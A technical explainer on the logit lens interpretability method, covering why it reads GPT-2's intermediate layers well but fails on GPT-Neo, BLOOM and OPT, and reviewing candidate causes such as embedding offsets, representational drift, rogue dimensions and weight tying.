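# Why the Logit Lens Fails on GPT-Neo and Other Language Models

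## What is the logit lens, and why does it work on GPT-2?

The logit lens is a method for seeing which words a language model would predict next if its computation ended at an intermediate layer. A language model normally passes a text through a long series of layers and converts the result into a prediction only after the last layer. The logit lens applies this final step to an intermediate layer's output instead.

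The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in the 2020 post *interpreting GPT* and demonstrated it on GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019. It works surprisingly well on GPT-2, but nostalgebraist reported in May 2021 that it does not work well on GPT-Neo, an open model of similar design. Researchers still use and teach it. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts methods like it for non-experts, and the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) both present it as a basic tool.

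### How GPT-2 gets from text to a prediction

GPT-2 processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary of 50,257. At each position i, it predicts the token at position i+1.

The model first looks up each token's vector in an embedding matrix, a table with one row per vocabulary token, and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. These vectors have 768 entries in the smallest GPT-2 and 1,600 in the largest, GPT-2 1558M (1,558 million parameters), which nostalgebraist mostly worked with.

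The vector then goes through a stack of blocks (48 in the 1558M model). Each block has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier positions, and a feed-forward part (usually called the MLP), which works on one position at a time. Each part computes an update and adds it to the vector. The vector for one position after a given block is the hidden state, written h, and the running sum of these updates is the residual stream.

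Before either part of a GPT-2 block reads the hidden state, layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift to each entry. The original 2017 transformer normalised after each part instead, as *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (2026) points out. GPT-2's order matters for the lens because it keeps the residual stream a plain sum from beginning to end.

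After the last block, the model applies one more layer normalisation, and then the unembedding matrix W_U turns the final hidden state into one score, called a logit, for each vocabulary token. Softmax converts the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. In GPT-2, the unembedding matrix is the transpose of the embedding matrix, an arrangement called weight tying.

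### The lens is the model with its remaining blocks deleted

The post explains that the same matrix translates between tokens and vectors at both ends of the model, so one can try it on the vectors in between and see whether the results make sense.

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, gave a derivation that shows more clearly what the method assumes. Write F_ℓ(h_ℓ) for everything that block ℓ adds to the residual stream. Then one block does this:

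$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + F_\ell(h_\ell)$$

Apply the rule over and over, up to the last block L, and the model's real output becomes a function of the hidden state at any layer one likes:

$$\text{logits} = \text{LayerNorm}\big[h_\ell + F_\ell(h_\ell) + F_{\ell+1}(h_{\ell+1}) + \dots + F_L(h_L)\big]\,W_U$$

Now set every remaining update to zero. What is left is the plain logit lens:

$$\text{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \text{LayerNorm}[h_\ell]\,W_U$$

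The logit lens requires no training. (In the 2020 plots, nostalgebraist normalised the vectors but left out the learned scale and shift, a small departure from this formula.) After the last block, no updates remain to drop, so the lens agrees with the model by construction. At earlier blocks, its output isn't guaranteed to be meaningful. Reading GPT-2 1558M after its 12th block skips the remaining 36, and the result is sensible only if the hidden state is already in a format that the output layer expects, which is how *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes the assumption.

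### What the lens showed on GPT-2

nostalgebraist ran the 1558M model on the abstract of the GPT-3 paper and plotted two consecutive stretches of ten tokens from the middle of it. The first plots are grids, with tokens along the bottom, layers up the side, and in each cell the lens's top guess. Many of the intermediate guesses are wrong in an understandable way. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", some layers give "oreceptor", as in autoreceptor, before the model arrives at the correct "oregressive". After "model with 175" the guess is "million" for a while. The model then ends on a comma, when the actual next word was "billion".

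As that last case illustrates, the lens should converge on the model's own final answer, and it does so whether or not that answer is right.

The lens's output usually progressed from occasional nonsense in the early layers to words of the right part of speech or register, and then to good guesses in the later layers, though some of these phases were sometimes missing. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) found a related pattern with a trained version of the lens, in which early layers mostly predict very frequent tokens and deeper layers increasingly replace them with rarer ones that fit the context.

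Each layer's top guess leaves out most of the distribution, so nostalgebraist also plotted how each layer ranked the token that the model finally puts first. By the middle of the network, the set of likely tokens had usually narrowed a great deal, even where the leading candidates were still in the wrong order.

The third kind of plot used KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution q is from another, p:

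$$D_{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_v p(v)\,\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

It is zero when the two agree on every token v, and it grows large when q gives almost no probability to tokens that are likely under p. With the final output as p and each layer's lens reading as q, the divergence shrank smoothly over the layers, except for a sharp drop at the first block. The raw embedding's divergence was well past 30, where nostalgebraist had capped the colour scale, and the first block removed most of it.

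### The missing input

Early layers almost never decoded to the input token. This jump puzzled nostalgebraist, who had expected early layers to look like the input token and late layers to look like the output, with a gradual change somewhere in the middle.

Two commenters, Gurkenglas and algon33, pointed out that the plot exaggerated the effect. KL divergence is asymmetric, so a big move towards the output need not be an equally big move away from the input. nostalgebraist therefore repeated the measurements with the input as the reference. There was still a quick jump after the first block, but it was far smaller, and the input token often kept a rank in the hundreds or thousands, which is much better than chance in a vocabulary of 50,257. How well the model preserved a token also depended on context. The first, second and third commas in the same passage changed in starkly different ways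 across the layers.

Later evidence mostly supports the original observation. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Understand IOI in GPT-Neo* reports that decoding GPT-2's embeddings directly, before any block has acted, nearly always gives the input token as the top result. So the token is readable at the start, and the first block changes this. *Copy Suppression* (2023) tested whether the rest of the network needs the original embedding. On GPT-2 Small, subtracting it from the residual stream just after the first MLP lowered the model's loss very slightly, from 3.047 to 3.044. This is only the smallest GPT-2 model, but one would have expected removing the embedding to raise the loss.

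Weight tying may be part of why GPT-2's earliest layers so often decode to oddities (nostalgebraist's example is "Garland") instead of a crude guess at the next word. With tied weights and no blocks, GPT-2's score for token B after token A would be the dot product of their embeddings, which is the same as its score for A after B. But in English "of the" is common and "the of" is not, so the first block has to move away from the raw embedding before the model can make a sensible prediction. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (2026) compared tied and untied versions of OLMo-1B. Its main finding was that the shared matrix came to resemble an output matrix. The tied model's first few layers were also harder to align with the final output.

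Another of the post's examples fits less well with the idea that the model's guesses steadily improve. The prompt contained the phrase "when people say plasma" twice, and the model correctly predicted the second "plasma". Yet the word ranked quite low in the lens's list until near the end, and reached the top only in the very last layers. The model had enough information somewhere to copy "plasma", but for most of the layers the lens didn't reveal it at the position where the copy was due.

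The information may have been stored at a different position. nostalgebraist found that the *first* "plasma" in the prompt was still strikingly well preserved at its own position in later layers, so attention could have retrieved it from there late in the network. nostalgebraist guessed that early layers preserve rare or surprising tokens for this purpose, but then "G" and "PT" in the GPT-3 abstract should have been preserved too, and they were not.

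### Why the method works at all

The lens would be useless on some models whose outputs are identical to GPT-2's. Suppose each layer of GPT-2 first rotated its vector in some arbitrary way, and everything downstream were adjusted to match. A rotation destroys no information, so the outputs would stay the same for every text. But the intermediate vectors would be hR where GPT-2 has h (R being the accumulated rotation), and the unembedding matrix, which fits only the final layer's coordinates, would turn them into meaningless predictions.

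nostalgebraist offered this as a thought experiment, and it has a consequence for everything that follows. Whether the lens works is a fact about the coordinates in which a model stores its intermediate results. Two models can compute the same thing and differ completely in how readable they are. What needs explaining is why training left GPT-2 in the readable condition, and the post gives two reasons.

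One reason is the residual connections. Each block outputs x + f(x), so the coordinates stay the same when f is zero. To rotate them, f would have to produce xR − x in addition to whatever else it computes. The coordinates therefore tend to stay the same from block to block unless there is some reason to change them.

The other reason is weight decay, a penalty during training on the sum of the squared weights. It favours spreading a job over many layers. Very roughly, one weight of size 1 incurs a penalty of 1, while forty-eight weights of size 1/48 add up to the same total but incur a combined penalty of 1/48. The model will therefore tend to change its vector a little at a time, so readings from neighbouring layers should look alike. nostalgebraist thought these two reasons would make the whole phenomenon unsurprising, except that neither predicts the abrupt loss of the input.

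Belrose and colleagues later tested the first reason on Pythia 6.9B, a model from a different family. The theory, from 2017 work on image classifiers, is that residual connections encourage each block to move the hidden state in a direction that reduces the loss. To a first approximation, the final loss equals the loss at an intermediate layer plus the sum, over the remaining blocks, of each update's inner product with the gradient (the direction in which the loss rises fastest). Training should therefore make those inner products negative. In Pythia they were negative at least 95% of the time at every layer. The alignment was weak, with cosine similarities never above 0.05 in absolute value, but far stronger than it would be for random vectors of that dimension. Alignment this weak also leaves blocks plenty of room to write information that has little to do with the current next-token prediction.

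The same team replaced each of Pythia's 32 layers, one at a time, with a step that passes its input through unchanged. Removing the first layer seriously hurt the model's performance, which fits the odd behaviour of GPT-2's first block. Removing any other layer barely changed performance. The lens is a much harsher intervention because it removes all the remaining blocks at once.

nostalgebraist did not claim that the lens shows everything. The post says that the word "lens" was chosen because this is one way among others of extracting information, and that the hidden states presumably hold more than logits over tokens can reveal. *PatchLens* spells out how a reading can mislead in either direction: later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10, and information that they do rely on may never appear near the top of the list. Nor does finding a word in a layer prove that the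 model uses it there, since the lens only reads the hidden state and never intervenes on it.

### GPT-Neo

The logit lens failed on a GPT-Neo model from EleutherAI, which Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao founded in July 2020 as a chat server for people who wanted to replicate GPT-3 in the open. EleutherAI's *GPT-Neo* page describes the series as its first attempt at GPT-3-like models. The models have 125 million, 1.3 billion and 2.7 billion parameters. EleutherAI trained them on the Pile, its 825 GiB collection of English text from 22 sources, and released the two larger ones in March 2021.

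The GPT-Neo models are competent for their size. EleutherAI's model card, *GPT-Neo 1.3B*, reports that this version scored 57% on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, while the largest GPT-2 scored 51%. It scored slightly lower than that GPT-2 on two tests of common sense, Winogrande and HellaSwag. Like GPT-2, GPT-Neo has residual connections and by default uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding. Those features are evidently not enough to make a model's middle layers readable.

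## What went wrong on GPT-Neo, and does keeping the last block repair it?

nostalgebraist documented the failure in a Colab notebook (a web document with runnable code), announced on 17 May 2021 in an edit to *interpreting GPT*. The tuned lens paper's bibliography gives its title as "logit lens on non-gpt2 models + extensions". The notebook tried the lens on models from 125 million to 2.7 billion parameters, including GPT-Neo and CTRL, a model Salesforce released in 2019. It also looked separately at what the attention and MLP parts of each block contribute, and tried a different way of decoding hidden states, which according to the edit "dramatically helps with interpreting some models".

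Aryaman Arora later wrote in a LessWrong comment about the notebook's results that the plain lens was decent on GPT-2 models of various sizes but basically useless on GPT-Neo, where it gave extremely unlikely tokens at every layer before the last. The larger GPT-Neo models were slightly better, with a few partly readable layers, but still bad. These errors are worse than the lens's mistakes on GPT-2, such as guessing "oreceptor" after "an aut", which is wrong but does make a word. Because the problem on GPT-Neo continued right up to the last layer, early layers having processed too little of the context can't be the only cause.

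### The last-block lens

nostalgebraist's alternative decoder keeps the model's last block. Where the plain lens sets every remaining update to zero, this one sets all but the final update to zero. In the notation of Belrose and colleagues, with F_L for what the last block adds:

$$\text{LastBlockLens}(h_\ell) = \text{LayerNorm}\big[h_\ell + F_L(h_\ell)\big]\,W_U$$

GPT-Neo-2.7B has 32 blocks. To read it after block 12, we take the hidden states at that point, skip blocks 13 to 31, and run block 32 as if those states had come out of block 31. Block 32 adds its update, and the model's usual output step follows. Because attention uses earlier positions, block 32 needs the block-12 hidden states for the preceding text as well as for the position we want to read.

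The thought experiment about rotated vectors shows why this might help. Suppose a model stores hR at its intermediate layers, and its last block rotates the vector back. Ignoring that block's own layer normalisation, its update would be F_L(x) = xR⁻¹ − x. The plain lens would give nonsense at every layer before the last, and the last-block lens would read all of them:

$$hR + F_L(hR) = hR + (h - hR) = h$$

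In a model like this, the last block and the unembedding matrix decode the hidden state together, so a lens that leaves out the block uses only part of the decoder. Such a lens should produce roughly what Arora describes for GPT-Neo, which is nonsense until the last layer.

But the last block also does ordinary computation. Its attention can copy a word from an earlier position, and its MLP can combine information that no earlier block had combined. If a sensible word appears in the last-block reading of layer 12, layer 12 may already have held that prediction in an unfamiliar format, or it may have held only the information from which block 32 computed it. The plain lens is much less exposed to this problem because it consists of one normalisation and one fixed matrix.

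Bad readings are also hard to interpret. During training, block 32 only received the output of block 31, so it may mishandle a layer-12 state even when that state contains a good prediction.

Last-block plots also look better near the top for a trivial reason. Applying the last-block lens to the output of block 31 is the same as running the rest of the model, so the lens is guaranteed to match the final prediction one block earlier than the plain lens is.

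### How much of GPT-Neo becomes readable?

Belrose and colleagues ran the last-block lens on GPT-Neo-2.7B, using an excerpt from the abstract of the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer. They found no interpretable predictions before layer 21, about two thirds of the way through the network, and called the extension "only partially successful".

If GPT-Neo were simply the rotated model described above, with one fixed change of format that a single block undoes, there would be no such gap. The format might keep changing from layer to layer, or the earlier layers might not contain a useful prediction. The tuned lens, which learns a separate correction for each layer, did produce sensible tokens from earlier layers of the same model, so format is probably at least part of the problem.

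One passage of text is thin evidence, but Belrose and colleagues also measured how the lens behaves on average over a large sample from the models' validation data. They asked whether it systematically favours some tokens over others, compared with the model's final output. For each vocabulary token v, they averaged the probability that the lens at layer ℓ assigns to it, over all T positions in a text x and over all texts in a dataset D:

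$$q_\ell(v) = \mathbb{E}_{x \in D}\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} q_\ell(v \mid x_{<t})\right]$$

Here x_{<t} is the text before position t. The same average over the model's real output gives p(v). The lens is unbiased if the two averages agree for every token, and the lens bias is the KL divergence between them, measured in bits (that is, with logarithms to base 2):

$$\text{bias}_\ell = D_{KL}(p \,\|\, q_\ell)$$

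For example, if GPT-Neo gives "the" an average probability of 5% and the lens at some layer averages 0.2%, that difference adds to the bias, while errors that cancel out over many positions don't add to it.

On GPT-Neo-2.7B, the bias was around 4 to 5 bits at most layers and persisted until the end of the network. This means the lens underestimated the probability of the tokens GPT-Neo actually predicts by a factor of roughly 16 to 32 (2^4 to 2^5). For comparison, Belrose and colleagues computed the same quantity between the final outputs of two Pythia models, one with 160 million parameters and one with 12 billion. Despite the difference in size, the bias of the smaller model relative to the larger one was 0.0068 bits, a factor of about 1.005.

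Both GPT-Neo results, the unreadable layers before 21 and the 4 to 5 bits, come from the lens with the last block included, so they measure the error that remains after the repair.

Lack of context alone wouldn't produce a bias of this size. If a layer's predictions didn't depend on the text and just gave every token its average probability under the model, they would be useless, but their bias would be zero. So a low bias doesn't prove that a lens is good. But the average KL divergence at individual positions can't be smaller than the bias, which is the divergence between the averages. The last-block lens's predictions must therefore diverge from the model's by at least 4 to 5 bits per position, on average, at most layers of GPT-Neo.

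Belrose and colleagues also conclude that the lens's successive readings can't be the beliefs of a rational agent responding to new evidence. The 2020 post had described the lens as showing what GPT "believes" after each step. A rational agent's beliefs shouldn't move in a predictable direction, because anyone who could predict it could profit by betting against the agent. Someone who finds out which tokens the lens underrates at a given layer can easily do this, by betting that the next token will be one of them, and can expect to make money indefinitely. The same bets wouldn't work against GPT-Neo's actual output, so the problem is with the readout and not necessarily with the model.

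### BLOOM and OPT return the input

Belrose and colleagues also found the lens unreliable on BLOOM, a multilingual open model, and on the 125-million-parameter version of Meta's OPT. In more than half of the layers of these two models, the lens's top guess was often the *input* token. On the 560-million-parameter BLOOM, the lens gave the input token very high probability at many layers and positions.

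This is nearly the reverse of GPT-2, where the input token disappears from the lens's output after the first block. One plausible explanation is that the residual stream starts out as the input token's embedding. If no early block removes that embedding, and the model uses the same matrix to embed and unembed tokens, the lens will return the input token. A token near the top of the lens's list is usually a candidate for the next word in GPT-2, but in BLOOM it may be left over from the current one.

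The plain logit lens's poor predictions on BLOOM and GPT-Neo also kept researchers from extending an earlier experiment to those models, as Belrose and colleagues point out. In that experiment, Halawi and colleagues used the lens on prompts containing wrongly answered examples and found that predictions from earlier layers were often more robust to those examples than the final output was.

### DoLa on newer models

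DoLa (Chuang et al., 2024), a method that builds on the lens, offers a way to check newer model families. It is meant to make a model's answers more factual by comparing the final prediction with an earlier layer's. The idea is that factual knowledge enters in the later layers, so a token that gains a lot of probability there is more likely to be true.

At each step, DoLa applies the lens to a set of candidate layers and picks the layer P whose distribution differs most from the final one (by Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL divergence). It discards tokens whose final probability is below some fraction of the top token's. Then it scores the remaining ones by how much they have gained:

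$$\text{score}(v) = \log\frac{q_L(v)}{q_P(v)}$$

where q_L is the final distribution. A softmax turns the scores back into probabilities. Suppose one answer goes from 0.20 at layer P to 0.40 at the end, and another goes from 0.05 to 0.35. The model alone would choose the first answer. DoLa chooses the second, which has grown sevenfold instead of twofold.

Chuang and colleagues had reported results only for the first generation of Meta's Llama models. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested DoLa on ten models from seven families. One of its benchmarks was TruthfulQA, a set of questions that can lead models to give false but human-sounding answers. In the table, MC1 is the share of questions on which the one correct option gets the highest score, and MC2 is the share of the total score that goes to correct options.

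| Model | MC1 without DoLa | MC1 with DoLa | MC2 without DoLa | MC2 with DoLa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 7B | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.52 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.52 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.51 |
| Qwen 2 72B | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.63 | 0.46 |

These are DoLa's scores with the settings that gave each model its best MC1, so the comparison favors DoLa. Even the gain on Llama 1 is smaller than in the original study, which reported an MC2 of 0.64. Da Silva and colleagues found that this figure was computed without the softmax, treating raw scores as log-probabilities. Pythia gained on the first benchmark, but on a second one, made up of factual news completions, DoLa lowered its accuracy from 51% to 48%.

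To find out why, Da Silva and colleagues used the lens to follow the probabilities of correct and incorrect TruthfulQA answers through the layers. Both stayed low until they began to rise sharply at the same late layer. Comparing the final output with an early layer therefore does little to distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. This can't be the whole explanation, because Llama 1 7B and Pythia 6.9B also show the shared rise, and DoLa helped both on this benchmark.

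Da Silva and colleagues write the lens formula without the final layer normalisation. If their code also omits it, hidden states with small entries would give small logits, and softmax would spread the probability thinly over the whole vocabulary. This could explain some of the low probabilities in the early layers, which is another reason to be cautious about those results.

They looked for a cause and mostly didn't find one. Differences in depth, vocabulary size, activation function and several other design choices showed no clear relation to how well the method worked. OLMo's developers have released checkpoints from throughout its training, and the late rise was already there after 100 billion training tokens. Unlike the rest, Google's Gemma 2 9B had a lens probability of nearly 1 for its top token in early layers. It was also the only model trained to imitate a larger model's outputs,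 which may or may not be the reason.

### Late, or only unreadable until late?

If the probability of the answer stays near zero until layer 25, the lens alone can't show whether the model doesn't compute the answer until then or computes it much earlier in a form that the unembedding matrix can't decode. In the rotated model, for example, the lens would show nothing before the last block even if the answer had been complete since block 5.

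*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), a study of why telling a model to avoid a word can backfire, found that the word's lens probability stayed near zero through layers 0 to 21 of a 28-layer model. It concludes that the model had not yet "decided" on any token, but the near-zero values might equally well mean that the lens doesn't work in those layers. The late layers do contain a real difference. When the model avoided the word, the probability peaked around layer 25 and then fell, and when the model used it, the probability kept rising. *The Latin Substrate* (2026), on how models choose which script to write in, uses the lens more carefully. It applies the lens only to the last ten layers and treats the results as a sign of what one can decode there, not as direct evidence of what causes the output.

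Activation patching can help settle the question. It replaces a hidden state in one run of the model with the corresponding state from another run to test whether the output changes. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) applied both patching and the logit lens to a version of OLMo 7B answering multiple-choice questions about colours. Patching the output of layer 24 changed the model's final answer, but the lens showed the answer emerging only over later layers. The gap between the two methods is modest, since layer 24 of 32 is still fairly late.

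*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* tested when Pythia 6.9B narrows down its possible answers. It took hidden states from a prompt whose possible answers were "positive" and "negative", and inserted them into a run on a question with options A to D. When the states were inserted at an early layer, the model still answered with a letter. Past a certain layer, it answered "positive" or "negative" instead, so by then the hidden state already determined which answers were possible. The tuned lens put this transition at about the same depth, usually within the first half of the model. Da Silva and colleagues also studied Pythia 6.9B, and saw answer probabilities stay low until late layers. The tasks were different, but the model seems able to narrow down its options well before the plain lens gives any of them much probability.

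## Why can the model predict well when its middle layers look like nonsense?

According to *interpreting GPT*, residual connections help to keep GPT-2's coordinates stable. GPT-Neo has the same connections, so either its coordinates change anyway or something else makes its layers unreadable.

Model size doesn't explain why GPT-Neo's middle layers look like nonsense. *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (2026) reports that the plain logit lens is adequate on GPT-2 and agrees less with trained lenses as models grow. But GPT-Neo 125M is about as small as the smallest GPT-2, and Arora found the larger GPT-Neo models slightly more readable than the small ones.

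The model can predict well because each block processes the hidden state with its own weights, which training fits to the output of the earlier blocks. Only the final hidden state has to work with the unembedding matrix. The rotated version of GPT-2 was an extreme case of this. Intermediate states can also work for the next block but not for the output layer in more ordinary ways. Researchers have measured some of these on GPT-Neo and some only on other models, and they haven't measured others.

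### A constant that the lens leaves out

Belrose and colleagues point out that zero is a somewhat arbitrary value for the plain lens to put in place of the remaining updates. If the updates after layer ℓ don't average to zero over many texts, the lens also throws away a constant that the model may rely on:

$$b_\ell = \sum_{j=\ell}^{L} \mathbb{E}\big[F_j(h_j)\big]$$

Suppose a model without normalisation has a vocabulary of two tokens and hidden states with two entries. Token A has the output vector (1, 1) and token B has (1.5, 0). A token's score is the dot product of its output vector with the hidden state. The final hidden state is (0, 2) in one text and (0, −2) in another. At an earlier layer, both states also contain an offset of (6, 0), which the later blocks always remove.

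| Hidden state | Score of A | Score of B | Top token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final, first text: (0, 2) | 2 | 0 | A |
| Final, second text: (0, −2) | −2 | 0 | B |
| Earlier, first text: (6, 2) | 8 | 9 | B |
| Earlier, second text: (6, −2) | 4 | 9 | B |

The lens gives B for both texts, although the second entry of the earlier state already distinguishes them perfectly. Subtracting (6, 0) corrects both readings.

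A failure of this kind also produces lens bias. After softmax, the model gives A an average probability of 50% over the two texts, and the lens gives it about 14%, a bias of roughly half a bit. GPT-Neo-2.7B's bias is much larger at most layers, so an omitted constant is a plausible cause. This evidence is indirect, because other errors can also make a lens favour some tokens.

The offset need not disrupt the blocks in between. If a block multiplies its input by a matrix M, an input of h + c gives hM + cM, and cM is the same for every text. The block can cancel it with a learned constant of its own, such as the shift in its layer normalisation. But the lens has only the constants that training fitted to the final layer.

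### The offset in GPT-Neo's embeddings

GPT-Neo has a very large constant offset at the start of the network. Arora came across it in the LessWrong discussion of Neel Nanda's post *A Walkthrough of Interpretability in the Wild*, after computing the average cosine similarity between pairs of token embeddings. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The average was 0.960 in GPT-Neo 125M and 0.225 in GPT-2 small.

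Another commenter, very probably Nanda, didn't believe the number at first and suggested that only a massive constant offset could explain it. The commenter then found that the embeddings had an average norm (length) of 11.4, and that their mean had a norm of 11. The average cosine similarity was 0.93 in this calculation and fell to 0.0024 once the mean was subtracted.

These figures fit together. Write each token's embedding as m + d, where m is the mean and d is what distinguishes the token. Since the d's average to zero, the average dot product of two embeddings is just m·m, or 11². Dividing by the two lengths gives

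$$\frac{11^2}{11.4^2} = \frac{121}{130} \approx 0.93$$

By the Pythagorean theorem, d has a length of about 3. So an embedding in GPT-Neo 125M is mostly a vector of length 11 that every token shares, plus a much shorter part that identifies the token.

With tied weights, this matters for the lens in a way that is easy to get wrong. The offset in the *output* vectors does nothing, because it adds the same amount to every token's score and softmax cancels it. The offset in the *hidden state* does the damage. Suppose we decode the embedding of token u directly. Apart from terms that are the same for all candidates, the score of token v is

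$$m \cdot d_v + d_u \cdot d_v$$

The useful second term is about 3² = 9 for the correct token. The first term doesn't depend on u and can reach 11 × 3 = 33 for a token whose d points along m, so even a token whose d is only modestly aligned with m can score higher than the correct one. Arora saw this in practice. Unlike GPT-2's embeddings, GPT-Neo's always decoded to the token with the longest vector, whatever the input was.

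This is one of the few candidate causes that anyone has measured on GPT-Neo itself, but the measurement is of the embeddings, so it doesn't prove that an offset makes layer 12 unreadable. For one thing, GPT-Neo adds a position vector to each embedding before the first block. In *Mech Interp Puzzle 1* (2023), which asks readers to explain the same high similarities, Nanda notes that the offset is interchangeable with the average of these position vectors. Adding them could therefore cancel part of the offset or increase it.

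Models other than GPT-Neo also have a large mean hidden state. *Understanding Counterbalancing Subtractions* (2023) reports that the mean is large at every layer of transformers generally, including GPT-2 XL, the 1558M model that nostalgebraist could read well with the logit lens. A commenter on Nanda's puzzle says that the hidden states of GPT-2 small form two clusters, and that their high similarity to one another nearly disappears when each cluster's mean is subtracted from the states in that cluster.

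An offset that stays the same through to the final layer would be harmless, because the output layer would be fitted to it. In the two-token example, the problem arose because the later blocks removed (6, 0). Neither commenter tested for this cause in GPT-Neo, which would require comparing the mean hidden state at each layer with the mean at the final layer and seeing which tokens the difference favours.

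No one seems to know what the offset is for. Nanda admits to having no great explanation, but suggests that it probably helps control the scale of layer normalisation. Adding a large constant vector whose entries vary would raise the standard deviation, so everything else would be smaller after normalisation. This could set how strongly the first blocks respond to a token's identity, though that is conjecture. Arora thought it seemed inefficient for later layers to have to work around such an offset, but the learned constants in every block may make this easy.

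### When the coordinates themselves change

Now suppose the two-token model has no offset, but its earlier layer keeps the distinguishing information in the first entry instead of the second. The early states are (2, 0) and (−2, 0), and later blocks turn them into (0, 2) and (0, −2).

The lens now gets both texts wrong. For (2, 0), A scores 2 and B scores 3, so the lens predicts B, but the model will predict A. For (−2, 0), A scores −2 and B scores −3, so the lens predicts A, but the model will predict B.

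No constant shift can correct both readings. Adding the same vector to both states changes A's score minus B's by the same amount, k, so the difference becomes −1 + k for the first text and 1 + k for the second. The first must be positive and the second negative, so k would have to be both greater than 1 and less than −1. A matrix that swaps the two entries corrects both readings.

This error wouldn't show up as lens bias. The lens gives A a probability of 27% on one text and 73% on the other, which averages to the same 50% as the model's output. Changes of coordinates in real models are unlikely to be so symmetrical, and most would probably cause some bias. But a lens could be quite wrong about every text and still look unbiased. Subtracting the average state from each layer wouldn't help here, since the average is already zero.

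Belrose and colleagues looked for changes of this kind in Pythia 12B. For each layer they computed the covariance matrix of the hidden states, which records how much each coordinate varies over many tokens and which coordinates vary together. They then compared the matrices A and B of two layers with a version of cosine similarity:

$$\text{sim}(A,B) = \frac{\langle A, B\rangle_F}{\|A\|_F\,\|B\|_F}$$

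The numerator multiplies matching entries of the two matrices and sums the products. The denominator removes differences in overall size, so the similarity isn't affected if hidden states are longer at some layers than at others. In the example above, all the variance is in the first coordinate early on and in the second later, so the similarity is 0.

In Pythia 12B, the similarity between layers declined smoothly with distance once two unusual coordinates were excluded. Belrose and colleagues call this representational drift. They also found that the covariance often changes sharply at the final layer. If GPT-Neo follows the same pattern, that would fit the last-block lens results well. Keeping the last block would undo the sharp change and make the layers just before that block readable, but the gradual drift would still leave earlier layers unreadable.

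Some evidence suggests that drift matters for decoding. When Belrose and colleagues applied a correction fitted to one layer to another layer, the extra error was larger for pairs of layers with less similar covariances (a rank correlation of −0.78). But some changes that affect decoding leave the covariance unchanged. For example, multiplying every hidden state by −1 would make the lens rank the tokens in reverse.

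All of these results are from Pythia, whose architecture and training data are close to GPT-Neo's. They make drift a plausible cause of the failure on GPT-Neo, but we can't determine from them how much of the failure is due to drift and how much to a missing constant.

### Rogue dimensions

The two coordinates that Belrose and colleagues set aside in Pythia 12B first appear at layer 4 and vary so much that they dominate the covariance from then on. Such coordinates are called rogue dimensions, a term from Timkey and van Schijndel's *All Bark and No Bite* (2021).

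Timkey and van Schijndel were studying why the hidden states for unrelated words have such high cosine similarity in many language models. Cosine similarity is a sum with one term per coordinate, so they could work out how much each coordinate i contributes:

$$CC_i(u,v) = \frac{u_i v_i}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

A handful of coordinates accounted for most of the high similarity. If it were a general property of the space, all the coordinates would contribute about equally. For example, two unrelated vectors with 768 coordinates of typical size 1 have a cosine similarity of about 0. Setting one coordinate to 50 in both vectors raises the similarity to 0.77, even though the other 767 coordinates are still unrelated. A few coordinates could also account for the similarity between GPT-Neo's embeddings, but the norms in the LessWrong exchange don't show whether the offset of length 11 is spread over many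 coordinates or concentrated in a few.

Rogue dimensions can affect the lens through layer normalisation. If a hidden state has 2,560 entries, most of them around 1 in size, and two rogue entries of 100, the standard deviation is about 3 instead of 1. After normalisation, the ordinary entries are a third of their usual size, while the two rogue ones are still about 34. The unembedding matrix multiplies these two by its weights for those coordinates, and the results can easily outweigh the contributions of all the other entries. If the last block or two normally shrink the rogue entries, the lens's output is distorted but the model's own output is not.

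Deleting the rogue entries before decoding may not be safe either. Belrose and colleagues cite work by Kovaleva and colleagues in which removing an outlier direction drastically harmed a model's performance. A coordinate can matter to a model simply because it always has roughly the same large value. So when Belrose and colleagues remove a direction from the hidden state, they replace its value with the average over a dataset rather than zero.

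GPT-2 also has rogue dimensions, and the logit lens works on it, so their presence alone can't explain why the lens fails on GPT-Neo. The two models might differ in where these dimensions appear in the network, whether they disappear before the output, and how much weight the unembedding matrix gives them. Belrose and colleagues suggest rogue dimensions as a possible reason for bad lens readings in general, but don't test how much of GPT-Neo's error comes from them.

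### Did something in training cause it?

Arora suggested early on that GPT-Neo might be weird because, as far as Arora recalled, EleutherAI trained it without dropout. Dropout sets randomly chosen activations to zero during training so that a model doesn't depend too heavily on any one of them. Arora didn't explain how its absence would affect the logit lens, but did expect a model trained without it to have no "backup" attention heads, which take over when other heads are removed.

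A later commenter in the same discussion tested that expectation on GPT-Neo, using repeated sequences of random tokens. Four attention heads in layer 6 had the attention pattern needed to continue a repetition. Removing one of them raised the model's loss, and removing the other three lowered it. But once the first head was gone, removing the other three raised the loss, which suggests that they had been compensating for its absence. The commenter concluded that compensation still happens without dropout, but to a lesser degree. The effect of dropout on readability is untested.

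Tied embeddings are a better-supported explanation. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* compared GPT-Neo-2.7B with Pythia-2.8B, whose embeddings are untied. Both models have 32 layers and were trained on the Pile. The study trained a correction for each layer and measured the KL divergence that remained. At the input layer, it was about 17 bits for GPT-Neo and 7 bits for Pythia. The gap then widened to 15 bits before it began to narrow around layer 10.

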